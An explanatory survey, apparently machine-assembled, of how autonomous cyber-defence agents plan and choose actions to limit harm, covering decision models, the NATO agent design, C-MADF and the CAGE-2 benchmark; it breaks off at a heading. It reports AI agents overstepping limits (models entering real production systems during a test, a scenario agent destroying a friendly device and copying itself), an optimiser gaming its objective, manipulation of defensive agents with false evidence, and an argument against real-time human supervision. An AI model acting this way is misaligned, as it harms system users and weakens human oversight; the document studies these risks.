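# How autonomous agents can plan and choose actions to limit harm in live systems

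## How an agent's choice of action can harm a live system

An autonomous agent is software that observes its surroundings, then chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Engineers build such agents to remove intruders from a network, restart failed cloud services, or edit a company's records. Much of this work happens on live systems, which are computer systems in real use, so a mistaken action affects people or data immediately. For example, an agent that misreads an alert and cuts a hospital's booking server off the network disrupts patients' bookings just as an attacker could.

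How much damage an agent does depends on how it plans and selects actions. Planning means working out candidate sequences of actions and predicting their effects. Action selection means choosing among the candidates, which always include doing nothing. Much of the research is about when doing nothing is the right choice.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, a chapter that grew out of a NATO research project, defines an agent as software that resides on one or more devices, makes sense of its environment and acts in pursuit of its goals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling another program. Under either definition the agent changes things, whereas most security software does little more than watch, raise alerts and perhaps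 block a suspicious packet, and leaves the rest to staff.

### From observation to action

Suppose an agent guards the order server of an online shop. It reads logs, traffic counts and alerts from an intrusion detection system, which is software that flags traffic resembling an attack. From these it estimates the server's state, usually as a range of possibilities, such as a probable sales rush and a possible break-in. It then considers possible actions and predicts the result of each. These might include blocking one address, isolating the server (cutting its network connections), reinstalling it from a backup, and leaving it alone. The agent chooses one and sends the commands. Afterwards it checks whether the commands finished and, separately, whether the server changed as predicted. It then repeats the process with new observations.

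In Kott's version, the agent changes its plan whenever an action returns a status other than "done". Kott also lets the agent use fixed condition-action rules when there is no time to deliberate. These rules are fast, but whoever wrote them weighed the risks in advance, without seeing the case at hand.

### The decision as mathematics

The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in 1957. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, sets it out for computer security. An MDP has a set of states that the system can be in and a set of actions. For every state s and action a, transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each next state s′. A cost function c(s, a) turns outcomes into a number that the agent tries to keep low. (Hammar uses a reward function, which is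 the same thing with the sign reversed.) A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost:

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the later ones. "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the route by which the system got there makes no difference. Under that assumption the lowest achievable cost V(s) from any state satisfies Bellman's equation,

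V(s) = minimum over a of [c(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)].

In words, an action's price is what it costs now plus what it leaves the agent facing afterwards.

In an MDP, the agent can see which state the system is in, but a network defender usually cannot, because intruders hide. The partially observable version, or POMDP, which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965, adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent works from a belief state, which lists the probability of every possible state. After each action, it uses the transition probabilities to update this list. It then multiplies each entry by the probability of the latest observation in that state, and rescales the list to sum to one. The policy maps belief states to actions.

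*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a small example in which three supervisory computers control two water tanks. Each computer is in one of five conditions, depending on how far an attacker has got: undiscovered, discovered, scanned, broken into, or inspected, which means the attacker has learned from it how to control the tanks. Each tank is either running normally or not. At every step the defender can do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset throws the attacker out but may also interrupt operations for a while. The defender sees counts of network packets, which ordinary work also generates, but never the conditions themselves.

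| Condition or action | Cost at each step |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 |
| Attacker has broken into a computer | 1.5 |
| Attacker has inspected a computer | 3.5 |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 |
| Defender resets one computer | 2 |
| Defender resets one tank's process | 3 |

Suppose the defender is certain that the attacker has broken into one computer and gone no further. The penalty for this break-in is 1.5 in the current step and the penalty for a reset is 2, so a rule that compares only those two numbers leaves the computer alone. But one step later the attacker may have inspected the computer, which raises the penalty to 3.5 a step, and after that the defender may lose a tank, for a penalty of 10. Over two or three steps, leaving the computer alone can therefore lead to a larger total penalty than resetting it. Le and Stadler compared a one-step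 rule of this kind with a strategy learned by trial and error in simulation, and the learned strategy did better against all three simulated attackers.

Even this plant has 7,500 possible states, counting the attacker's latest move as part of the state. Exact belief updates were too slow, so Le and Stadler approximated the belief with 500 sampled states. A company network is much larger, and every planner for one uses some simplification like this.

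### What can go wrong for the people who use the system

The most common harm is lost availability, which means that a machine or service people need stops working. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists killed processes, disconnected systems and wiped machines among the likely mistakes of defensive agents. Researchers represent this harm by an availability cost, a penalty for making a machine or service unusable, even when the defender does it. In the water-tank example, a reset has an availability cost of 2 or 3.

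Corrupted or deleted data is harder to undo than downtime, which ends when the machine comes back, because lost data can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. Kott concedes that an agent may "break" the computer it protects, or "corrupt or delete important data", and that nothing can guarantee it won't. Irreversible steps seem to be a small share of what agents do at present, though a single one can destroy a database. Anthropic estimated from traffic on its public API in late 2025 and early 2026 that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the company could not see everything its customers had built downstream.

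Disclosure means that information reaches someone who should not have it, and restoring a backup cannot undo it. An agent can disclose information without breaking anything, for instance by copying logs that contain customers' names to an outside service while looking for a fault. The riskier groups of actions in Anthropic's data included retrieving patients' medical records for whoever asked.

Many of these harms are side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require. An agent could avoid them all by never acting, but that would leave the attack or fault unchecked. Researchers therefore compare an action with a do-nothing baseline, which is what would happen if the agent took no action. Kott makes this comparison for autonomous defenders, arguing that users should accept the risk of the agent harming a friendly computer only if the losses from not acting are larger.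 The argument is sound, but applying it requires estimates of both the risk and the losses.

### Where the mistake enters

An agent can cause the same outage through quite different errors, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An agent may cause harm because it is wrong about the state of the system it is acting on. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude models were doing hacking exercises in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they entered the production systems of three real organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. This happened in three of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The prompts implied that the targets were simulated, and if they had been, the same commands would have harmed nobody.

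An agent may know the state of a system and still predict the effects of an action wrongly. Le and Stadler's model assumes that actions take effect at once, but on a real network they take time and overlap. Their best strategy had higher costs on an emulated network, built from real software in containers, than in the simulation that trained it. They attribute the difference to the model being an approximation. The approximation also affects the agent's estimate of the state, because two weeks of measurement gave them 40,000 observations, and fully modelling how traffic depends on state and action would have needed about a hundred million.

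An agent that knows the system's state and predicts the effects of its actions perfectly will still pursue the wrong result if its cost function is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that was meant to balance load across the components of an AI model. The written objective omitted the requirement that components provide service, so the optimiser improved its score by sending some of them no traffic. Similarly, a network defender whose cost function counts intrusions but ignores downtime could improve its score by switching everything off.

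Lastly, a sound plan can fail in execution. In Le and Stadler's plant, a reset gives a tank's controller a new network address, and operators cannot supervise the tank again until their machines receive that address. If the reset succeeds but the address update fails, the tank runs unsupervised.

Krentsel and colleagues sort most of these errors into two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and it includes a faulty cost function. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, and it includes errors about states and effects. They argue that in an open and changing system nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People often recognise an unacceptable outcome only when they see it, and any fuller description of the world is another model that may leave something out. They allow exceptions for bounded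 problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. A company network is not bounded in this way, so any design for one leaves some residual risk, which is the chance of harm that remains after the safeguards have been applied.

### When acting pays

The basic rule is that acting pays only if the expected loss it averts exceeds the expected damage it does. Write p for the probability that an attack is real, A for the loss the action averts if it is, and D for the damage the action does either way. Then the agent should act when

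p × A > D, or equally when p > D/A.

In an example with invented figures, isolating the shop's order server for an inspection stops orders for four hours at $5,000 an hour, so D is $20,000. An intruder left alone would cost the shop $100,000 on average, and isolation would avert $80,000 of that because it comes too late to prevent the rest. The break-even probability of an intrusion is therefore 20,000/80,000, or 25%.

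An intruder is present on one day in a hundred. The detector raises an alert on 90% of those days and a false alert on 10% of the days without an intruder. Over 10,000 days, that makes 90 true alerts and 990 false ones, so the chance that any given alert is real is 90 in 1,080, or 8.3%. Isolating the server after an alert averts an expected $6,700 in losses but costs $20,000, so the agent should leave it connected. An agent that isolated the server at every alert would spend $21.6 million over those days to avert $7.2 million in losses.

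Suppose the attack, the server and the cost of downtime stay the same, but a better detector raises false alerts on only 1% of clean days. There are still 90 true alerts but now only 99 false ones, so the chance that an alert is real rises to 48%. Isolating the server now averts an expected loss of $38,000, which is more than the downtime costs, so the agent should isolate it. With these figures, isolation is the better choice when the false-alert rate is below about 2.7%.

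Waiting can also give the agent more information. With the poorer detector, one alert leaves the odds of an intruder at 1 to 11. A second alert is nine times as likely with an intruder as without one, so it raises the odds to 9 to 11, or 45%, and isolation becomes the better choice. This holds only if the two alerts are independent, and on real systems they may well not be. Hammar found many false alerts on a test network, and their number rose and fell with the number of ordinary clients, so two alerts during a sale may both be caused by the extra customers.

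The agent's designer can also give it milder actions than isolating the server, since an agent with only drastic actions will either overreact or do nothing. Suppose that blocking the server's outgoing connections costs $2,000 and averts $30,000 in losses if the intruder is real. If the probability of a real intruder is 8.3%, blocking is better than doing nothing by about $500 on average. It remains the best of the three options until the probability reaches 36%, when isolation becomes better.

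The rule has a long history in computer security. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, by Lee, Fan and colleagues, gives each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale. An attack that remotely takes full control of a machine has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 60. A simple probe, which only gathers information, has a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5. Their system responds when the damage cost is at least the response cost, so it only logs a probe. This comparison uses the worst-case damage and assumes the alert is correct. The paper counts false alarms separately, as a penalty for disturbing legitimate users. The penalty can be as high as 30, the damage cost of an attack that knocks out the service. If the decision included this penalty and the probability p that the attack is real, the system would respond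 to a full-control attack when 100p > 60 + 30(1 − p), assuming that the response prevents all the damage. It would then need to be at least about 69% sure that the attack is real.

Lee and colleagues also caution that putting an exact figure on every factor usually misleads, since not everything reduces to money and probabilities. They recommend using relative magnitudes instead. The same caution applies to the shop example, where the $100,000 is the least certain figure. Halving both it and the loss averted would double the break-even probability to 50%.

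A defender has to make a stream of decisions as alerts arrive. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) calculates the long-run cost of these decisions for a system with three states (normal, under attack, failed) and three actions (wait, defend, reset). Even with a detector that never errs, defending against every attack can cost more than waiting and resetting after a failure. For example, suppose an attack begins with probability 0.1 per step, succeeds with probability 0.2 per step, and does no harm until it succeeds. Suppose also that a defensive action stops the attack half the time, and that a reset always works and costs 10. By Kreidl's formulas, defending then has the lower long-run cost only if it costs less than about 3.4 per step.

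The conclusion depends heavily on whether a reset can recover from a failure. If a failure is catastrophic and a reset may not recover from it, as when an attacker wipes the only copy of a database, the best policy in Kreidl's model is to reset at the first sign of attack. Reviewers rejected the paper in 2010 as too simple to be of practical use, and Kreidl posted it in 2025 with little change. The model is still a good counterexample to the idea that a defender who sees an attack should always act immediately.

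With an imperfect detector, the best policy can still be a simple threshold, as in the shop example. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in a POMDP where the defender chooses when to intervene, some optimal policy acts whenever the probability of an intrusion exceeds a fixed threshold. This threshold accounts for everything that may happen later, so it need not equal the one-step ratio D/A. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) describes two limits of this approach: the attacker follows a fixed policy, and the defender learns when to act but not which action to take. The assumption about the attacker is more worrying for a live system. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that attackers who can manipulate a defensive agent may not need to cause a disruption themselves. They can feed the agent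 enough false evidence to cross its threshold, so that the agent takes the server down.

### Where a designer can step in

Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls it studied came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Designers can put such safeguards in five places.

- The actions allowed: an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however mistaken its estimate of the state.
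- The cost function: a realistic price on downtime and side effects makes a drastic action lose to a mild one unless the evidence is strong.
- The planner's predictions: a better model of what each action does to the system lets the agent discard a harmful plan before any command goes out.
- A check before acting: an approval gate holds an action back until a person or a rule allows it.
- Recovery afterwards: a rollback returns the system to a recorded earlier state, and where that is impossible a compensating action, such as a refund, makes up for the earlier one without restoring exactly what was there.

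## The NATO reference architecture for cyber-defence agents

From 2016 to 2020, a NATO research group worked on agents that defend military computers when no person is available to supervise them. Kott, Mancini and colleagues (2018) set out the group's first design for such an agent, which they call an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), in *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*. A second release followed in 2019. A reference architecture is a template that specifies the parts a system needs and what each part passes to the others, while engineers decide how to build them.

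### Why the agent acts alone

The design assumes a single military vehicle with several computers that run the radio, the weapons, the digital battle map and other systems. Malware has infected at least one of these computers, or the agent suspects that it has. In an office network, sensors would send their data to a central site, where analysts would find the malware and repair the machine remotely. A vehicle in combat cannot rely on this, because the enemy may be jamming its radio or the crew may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew probably has neither the skill nor the time to find the malware and repair the machine, and some vehicles have no crew.

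In the 2023 chapter, Kott adds that malware may spoof communications, forging messages that seem to come from a trusted sender. A remote analyst could then be reading forged reports. Kott also extends the case to civilian cars and aircraft, where an attack on the controls may call for a response within seconds.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of the group's workshop in Prague in October 2017, lists among its questions how to ensure that the agent takes no undesirable destructive actions. The 2018 design partly addresses this with rules of engagement, which in military use are orders that state when and where units may use force. They govern an AICA's destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, and permit them only on the computer where the agent resides. The design also lets a human controller observe, direct and modify the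 agent's actions, but only while the connection between them works.

### From a warning to a plan

The agent compares its sensor readings with patterns it has learned. When it finds an anomaly or a risk, it starts the planner. The planner has a repertoire of responses, which is a list of every action the agent can take, with the preconditions for each. It searches this repertoire with two functions:

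- f_a(s) gives the set of actions that are feasible in state s.
- f_w(s, a) gives the set of states that may follow if the agent takes action a in state s, possibly with their probabilities.

The planner applies the two functions in turn to build a tree of possible futures. Kott and colleagues give an example in which the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed unexpectedly, and the agent has detected an unfamiliar radio transmission. The function f_a returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the entire computer system. The function f_w then predicts that shutting down the radio may cause a weapon system to malfunction, so the agent finds this side effect before it sends any command.

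The planner finds the side effect only if f_w contains the link between the radio and the weapon. The designers expect to compute both functions in advance, as rules or trained neural networks, and to update them when the vehicle is overhauled or as the agent learns. A wiring change between updates could make a prediction wrong. The tree also grows quickly. With ten feasible actions at each step, it contains a million sequences of six actions, even if every action has only one possible outcome. Kott and colleagues accept that the planner will probably have to prune the tree, and pruning could remove the branch that contains the harm.

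The 2019 release suggests that the agent could improve the predictions by trying basic actions, such as closing a network port, and recording what stops working. It would do this while the vehicle is parked and no attack is under way. The designers consider this method unsuitable for most military situations.

### Choosing among the plans

The planner sends its plans one by one to a separate component, the action selector, which checks each plan against the agent's goals and against execution constraints, such as the technical configuration of the vehicle. The selector removes steps that do not fit the situation and adds preparatory, precautionary or follow-up steps. For instance, if a plan replaces a system file, the selector might add steps to copy the old file first and to check afterwards whether the program still starts.

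The selector then ranks the plans by criteria such as effectiveness, speed and risk. Each goal is a function that scores a predicted state by how far it fulfils that goal, and the relative importance of the goals can change during a mission. The architecture prescribes no formula for combining the scores, but a weighted sum would be the simplest. In an example with invented scores, shutting down the radio gets 0.9 for protecting data and 0.2 for continuing the mission, while doing nothing gets 0.3 and 0.9. If the vehicle is parked, and data protection has a weight of 0.7 and the mission 0.3, shutting down the radio ranks first with a total of 0.69, against 0.48 for doing nothing. In combat, with the weights swapped, doing nothing ranks first with 0.72, against 0.41. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on whoever sets the weights.

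If there is time, the selector can wait for more plans or ask the planner to refine one. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans to arrive. Kott's later fallback, the fixed condition-action rules, is even faster because it skips planning. Either shortcut makes sense when a few seconds' delay could be fatal, but both remove the comparison that would have shown a milder option. In the 2019 release's example of a changed system file discovered during combat, the planner suggests a short plan, which is to restore the file from a backup. This is fairly safe to do in a hurry, provided the backup is sound and the change was not a legitimate update.

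### Carrying out the plan

The execution component has administrator privileges, so it can do almost anything to the computer. The 2019 release therefore restricts it to atomic actions, which either finish completely or change nothing. This prevents damage such as a half-written configuration file. It does not prevent mistaken actions, since deleting the wrong database can also be atomic. A plan made of atomic actions is also not necessarily atomic as a whole. If a plan stops a service to replace a file and the replacement fails, the file is intact but the service is still down.

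Two checks after each action should catch such failures. Execution monitoring checks whether the action was completed, and effects monitoring checks its results. If either reports a problem, execution adjustment adapts the action or triggers a change of plan. When it cannot adapt the action, it contacts other agents, headquarters or a human operator to agree on a new plan, which may not be possible on a vehicle with no communications.

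### Twenty-eight seconds with Blue-17

The 2019 release reprints a scenario by Michael De Lucia, Allison Newcomb and Alexander Kott in which an agent, Blue-17, defends a device such as an Android phone against a malware agent, Red-35. The scenario's timings are illustrative. For each stage, the table adds the harm that could arise and the component that should prevent it, based on the functions Kott and colleagues assign to each component.

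| Time | What happens | Possible harm | Component that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity | It mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack | World state identification |
| 0.22 to 10 s | It asks headquarters and then two other agents for advice, and hears nothing | Real malware keeps working while it waits | Action selection, which judges urgency |
| 12 s | It isolates Red-35 and diverts its communications to a decoy system | It blocks a message that the mission needs | Planning beforehand, effects monitoring afterwards |
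| 23 s | A late reply from another agent, Blue-23, has an invalid signature | It takes a damaged message as proof that Blue-23 is compromised | World state identification |
| 28 s | It quarantines or destroys Blue-23 and installs a copy of itself on that device | It wipes out a healthy defender | Action selection, which applies the rules of engagement |

Blue-17 handles the first half well. It sits outside the operating system it protects, so malware there cannot easily feed it false information. It is not confident that Red-35 is malware, so it diverts the suspect's communications and watches what happens, which is milder than deleting the software. Diverting messages could still do damage, because a false alert could block a legitimate message that is essential to the mission.

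The ending is much harder to defend. Blue-17 takes a destructive action on another device, although the 2018 design allows such actions only on the agent's own computer. The design does let an agent copy itself to another friendly computer under "exceptional and well-specified conditions", but here the only evidence is one invalid signature. Signatures prevent an enemy from forging a valid message, but the enemy can still send an invalid one in Blue-23's name, and in this scenario that might be enough to get Blue-23 destroyed. Ignoring the message would have been safer. The paper suggests requiring several devices to approve before an agent copies itself, which would at least make this attack harder.

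### What the design concedes and leaves open

The 2018 design acknowledges that the agent may damage the computer it defends, a risk Kott repeats in 2023. The design weighs this risk against the death or destruction the enemy may cause if the agent does not act. On a battlefield, that comparison will often favour acting. A company defending its payroll server would lose less by waiting, so it should not accept the same trade-off.

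Holding back can also cause harm. In one of the 2018 scenarios, malware has infected the vehicle's battle management system, which shows the crew where friendly and enemy forces are. The defending agents notice odd traffic from this system to the radio equipment but leave the connection open because the mission depends on the system. The malware then takes over one of the radios and uses it to send out the positions. The agents assess which systems the vehicle can do without only after they lose control of the radio equipment. They then take those systems offline and tell the commander where the crew must switch to manual operation. An earlier assessment might have found a way to restrict the connection without cutting it.

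The 2018 release leaves several problems unstudied:

- revising a plan while the agent is carrying it out;
- coordinating planning and action selection with other agents or with headquarters;
- the protocols by which agents find each other, exchange information, negotiate and raise an alarm;
- monitoring and managing the agent's own security.

The first gap is serious because execution adjustment, the last defence against a plan that is going wrong, depends on revising plans. The second matters because plans that are safe alone can cause harm together. For example, one agent might move users to a backup server just as another takes that server down to reinstall it. The 2019 release leaves both problems open. Its list of research challenges also includes how an agent should fail safely, when someone should overrule its goals, and how to validate its performance before declaring the agent fit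 for service.

### Should a person intervene?

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, accept that autonomous defence can cause unintended harm, including to safety and security. To reduce this risk, they look to how developers train the agent, what feedback its algorithms receive, and what constraints limit it. In a 2023 chapter that draws on this work, Kott gives reasons to doubt real-time human supervision and says that human intervention during operation may even increase the harm.

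The argument relies on a comparison with self-driving cars. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the passenger must either grab the wheel or let the car run its collision-avoidance routine. Kott says the right choice depends on which of them is more likely to avoid the collision. It is probably the car, since the passenger has been driving less and is less alert. Kott thinks the person's odds are even worse in cyber defence, because roads and cars are designed for human drivers, whereas network events are too fast and numerous for anyone to follow. A person who interrupts the agent's plan halfway may also leave a service switched off.

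Kott instead proposes that people shape the agent's behaviour beforehand. Designers choose its goals, decision criteria and training data, and test it on a set of cases. Once it is operating, supervisors monitor it and adjust its goals and constraints, or give it more examples to learn from, without trying to steer individual decisions.

The argument is convincing for attacks that unfold in seconds, but it depends on the agent being more competent than the person, and Kott gives no error rates for either. A slow human may still be better at recognising false alerts, which cause much of the self-inflicted damage. The car comparison also concerns someone who takes over in the middle of a manoeuvre, whereas at an approval gate the person decides before the agent acts.

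Whether such a gate is worthwhile depends mostly on how fast the attack does damage. As an invented example, suppose half of the server isolations an agent proposes are mistaken, each mistake costs $20,000, and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. Review then saves an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × $20,000, or $8,000, per proposal. In the other half of cases, a real intruder keeps doing damage during the review. If the damage is $1,000 a minute, the delay costs an average of $500 a minute per proposal, so review is worthwhile if it takes less than 16 minutes. If the damage is $50,000 a minute, the limit is about 19 seconds. Both limits would be shorter if we counted cases where the reviewer wrongly blocks a good action. Kott's conclusion therefore holds for the faster attack but not the slower one, and an agent should treat the two differently.

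Shaping the agent beforehand is also limited, because designers can only write constraints for harms they foresee, and there are few examples of rare disasters. Learning can also undo what the designers intended. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott note that Blue-17 might learn from experience that requests to headquarters are generally fruitless and stop making them. The 2019 release has a related problem in its procedure for asking headquarters whether to remove a suspicious program. If headquarters doesn't answer, the agent decides for itself, so an enemy could remove the human check by jamming the radio.

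The NATO design allows for human involvement. Blue-17 spends about ten of its 28 seconds seeking advice. Kott also says that an agent may, in exceptional cases, have to contact a human controller or enter a fail-safe mode for safety, and that it needs outside help if malware defeats it. The disagreement is over which actions should wait for an answer, and for how long.

### Prototypes and a more restrictive design

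Kott and colleagues planned a first development phase of about two years, ending with experiments that would compare the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders. Kott's chapter describes three later projects. AICAproto21, which its developers assembled from open-source components, took a defensive action in response to an indicated attack, showing that some of the architecture's parts can work together. The Tactical Edge Agent is a design for places with little computing power and poor connections. Sentinel agents monitor a system's interfaces to detect an attack and work out which part of the system it has reached. Kott reports no rate of mistaken actions for any of the three.

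Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AICA-style agents have no formal restrictions on how they get from an alert to a response, so misleading evidence could cause them to disable their own services. To prevent such mistakes, their system, C-MADF, limits which actions are allowed at each stage of an investigation.

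The software first learns a causal model from past records, estimating which events on the network cause which others. It combines this model with a predefined list of investigation stages to produce a roadmap of the permitted moves from one stage to the next. The agent has 18 possible actions, and at each stage the software sets the probability of every action outside the roadmap to zero. For example, the agent cannot go from a first alert to "threat mitigated" without collecting evidence in between.

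Two learned policies then evaluate the remaining actions. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other, a cautious policy, for opposing disruptive actions that lack supporting evidence. The system refers the case to a person when the two policies disagree strongly or when a combined score for the clarity, completeness and confidence of the decision is too low. The agent is intended to act when this score is high and gather more evidence when it is middling.

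Zhang and colleagues prove that adding such a check cannot increase the rate of disruptive false positives, meaning disruptive responses to harmless activity:

rate with the check = rate without it − rate of false positives that the check blocks.

This is true of any check that only removes actions, including one that blocks everything, so the proof doesn't show how many real attacks the check lets through. A second result is that if each step has at most a probability ρ of following a wrong link in the roadmap, an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT wrong moves on average. With ρ at 2% and ten steps, the bound is one wrong move in every five investigations. The guarantee depends on the quality of the records from which the system learned the causal model.

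They tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attack and ordinary traffic recorded from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. They compared it with three existing detectors and with versions of C-MADF that each lacked one component.

| System | Attacks detected | Harmless cases flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| C-MADF, complete | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Best of the three existing detectors | 94.1% | 8.4% |
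| C-MADF without the causal model | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| C-MADF without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| C-MADF without the threat-stopping policy | 97.2% | 25.1% |

The complete system clearly had the lowest false-positive rate, and the causal model contributed most. The last row is odd because removing the threat-stopping policy leaves the cautious one in control, yet false positives rose from 1.8% to 25.1%. Zhang and colleagues say this shows that the threat-stopping policy helps keep detection sensitive, but detection improved slightly without it.

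They also report that 99.7% of the cases C-MADF flagged were real attacks. That figure depends on how common attacks are. The published rates imply that the data contained roughly six attacks for every harmless case, but attacks are rare on most live systems. If only 1% of cases were attacks and the detection rates stayed the same, about 35% of C-MADF's alerts would be real, compared with 10% for the best existing detector. In the earlier example of the shop's order server, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 25%, so the improvement would be enough to justify isolating the server after an alert. About two in three isolations would still be mistaken.

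The test measured how well C-MADF classified recorded traffic. It took no servers offline, so it did not measure how much disruption C-MADF's responses would cause, and Zhang and colleagues do not regard the results as evidence that it is ready for deployment. They also did not test whether the people who receive referred cases decide them well. They write that strong disagreement suspends execution, but their step-by-step procedure checks whether to refer a case only after the step that simulates or executes the action. On a live system, that check would have to come first, because otherwise the action could cause an outage before a person reviewed it.

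C-MADF would not solve the original NATO problem either, because an agent on a vehicle with a jammed radio cannot refer a case to anyone. The roadmap would still work, since it is stored on board, but the agent's designers would have to decide in advance what it does when its two policies disagree and no one answers.

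## Planning ahead in a simulated network: the CAGE-2 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on recorded traffic, which stays the same whatever the defender does. A planner needs a network that reacts to its actions. Practising on a live system would put its users at risk, so researchers use simulators. One of the most popular is CAGE-2, the second challenge in the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation series. DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, opened it to entries in April 2022, and within about two years researchers had tried more than 30 methods on it.

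### The task and its penalties

The simulated company has 13 machines in three zones separated by firewalls. The user zone has five office computers, the enterprise zone has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational zone has four machines, including the critical operational server. The attacker starts in the user zone and has to break into one machine after another to reach that server. It looks for machines, scans them, exploits their weaknesses and raises its access to administrator level. Once it controls the operational server, it can stop the service there. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows part of the layout and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, tries to take over every machine in a zone before it moves to the next.

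The defender takes one action per turn. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, or pick a machine and do one of the following:

- analyse it for signs of an intruder;
- start one of seven decoy services on it, to mislead the attacker;
- remove an intruder who lacks administrator access;
- restore it to a clean state, which removes any intruder but interrupts the machine's work.

The defender has 145 possible actions, counting each target and type of decoy separately. It sees 52 bits, four for each machine, but it never sees the attacker's true position.

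*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker has breached a user machine | 0.1 per turn |
| Attacker has breached a server | 1 per turn |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 per turn |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 each time |

In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) derived a formal model of the task from the simulator's source code. In their model, the defender incurs a penalty for a breach only when the attacker has administrator access.

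CAGE-2 penalizes the defender for causing downtime only when it restores a machine, and the penalty is 1 whether the machine is an office computer or the operational server. The penalty is 10 if the attacker stops that server, although the people who depend on it may not notice the difference between the two interruptions.

### Restore, analyse or wait

This example uses CAGE-2's penalties but invented timings. An alert suggests that the attacker has administrator access to an enterprise server, and five turns remain. If the alert is true and the defender does not intervene, the attacker breaches the operational server in turn 3 and disrupts it in turns 4 and 5. In each turn, the defender moves first and penalties apply at the end. The example assumes that analysis is always correct and that the attacker does not return once removed.

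Restoring the server at once carries a penalty of 1, whether or not the alert is true. Analysing first carries no penalty if the alert is false. If the alert is true, the attacker keeps the server for one turn before the defender restores it, for a total penalty of 2. If the defender waits out a real attack, the penalties are 5 for the enterprise server, 3 for the breach of the operational server and 20 for its disruption, a total of 28.

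| Choice | Cost if the alert is true | Cost if it is false | Expected cost, 10% chance it is true | Expected cost, 60% chance it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Analyse, then restore if necessary | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 28 | 0 | 2.8 | 16.8 |

Analysing first gives the lowest expected penalty until the probability of a real attack reaches 50%, and above that the defender should restore at once. Waiting is never the best choice here, because analysis carries no penalty in CAGE-2. On an office computer, it can be better to tolerate the intruder. If the attacker will get no further in the last five turns, leaving it there adds a penalty of at most 0.5, while restoring adds a penalty of 1.

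### Searching a tree of possible futures

Nobody can do this sum by hand for the whole task, because 145 actions allow about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of ten, even without counting the attacker's actions. Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers have used to play chess and other board games, simulates a small share of these futures and concentrates on the promising ones. When the defender cannot see the true state, the search works as follows.

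1. The planner keeps a sample of possible states. Hammar and colleagues use 1,000, and each is a complete guess about which machines the attacker holds. Together they approximate the belief state.
2. It draws one guess at random and simulates the future as if that guess were true.
3. It follows a tree whose branches alternate between the defender's actions and the observations that might follow them. At each choice it takes the action with the highest value of

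   average reward so far + c × √(ln N / n),

   where N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that then tried this action, and c sets how much the planner favours actions it has seldom tried.
4. At the edge of the tree it adds a new branch and plays on for a few turns under a simple fixed rule, such as doing nothing.
5. It adds the result to the averages of all the branches it passed through, and starts another simulation from step 2.
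6. When time runs out, it carries out the action with the best average.
7. It moves every guess forward by one turn, using the action it took. It then draws a new sample that favours the guesses under which the real observation was likely, and searches again.

The formula in step 3 keeps the planner from settling on an action too early. Suppose 50 simulations have reached the same decision point. The planner tried restoring in 40 of them, with an average reward of −1.2, and analysing in the other 10, with an average of −1.3. With c at 0.5, the formula gives −1.04 for restoring and −0.99 for analysing, so the planner tries analysing in the next simulation even though its average reward is slightly lower.

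The simulations start from different guesses, so the average for restoring a server includes futures in which the alert was false and the defender interrupted the server needlessly. The tree also branches on what the defender would observe, so a plan cannot rely on facts the defender could not know.

### What the causal version adds

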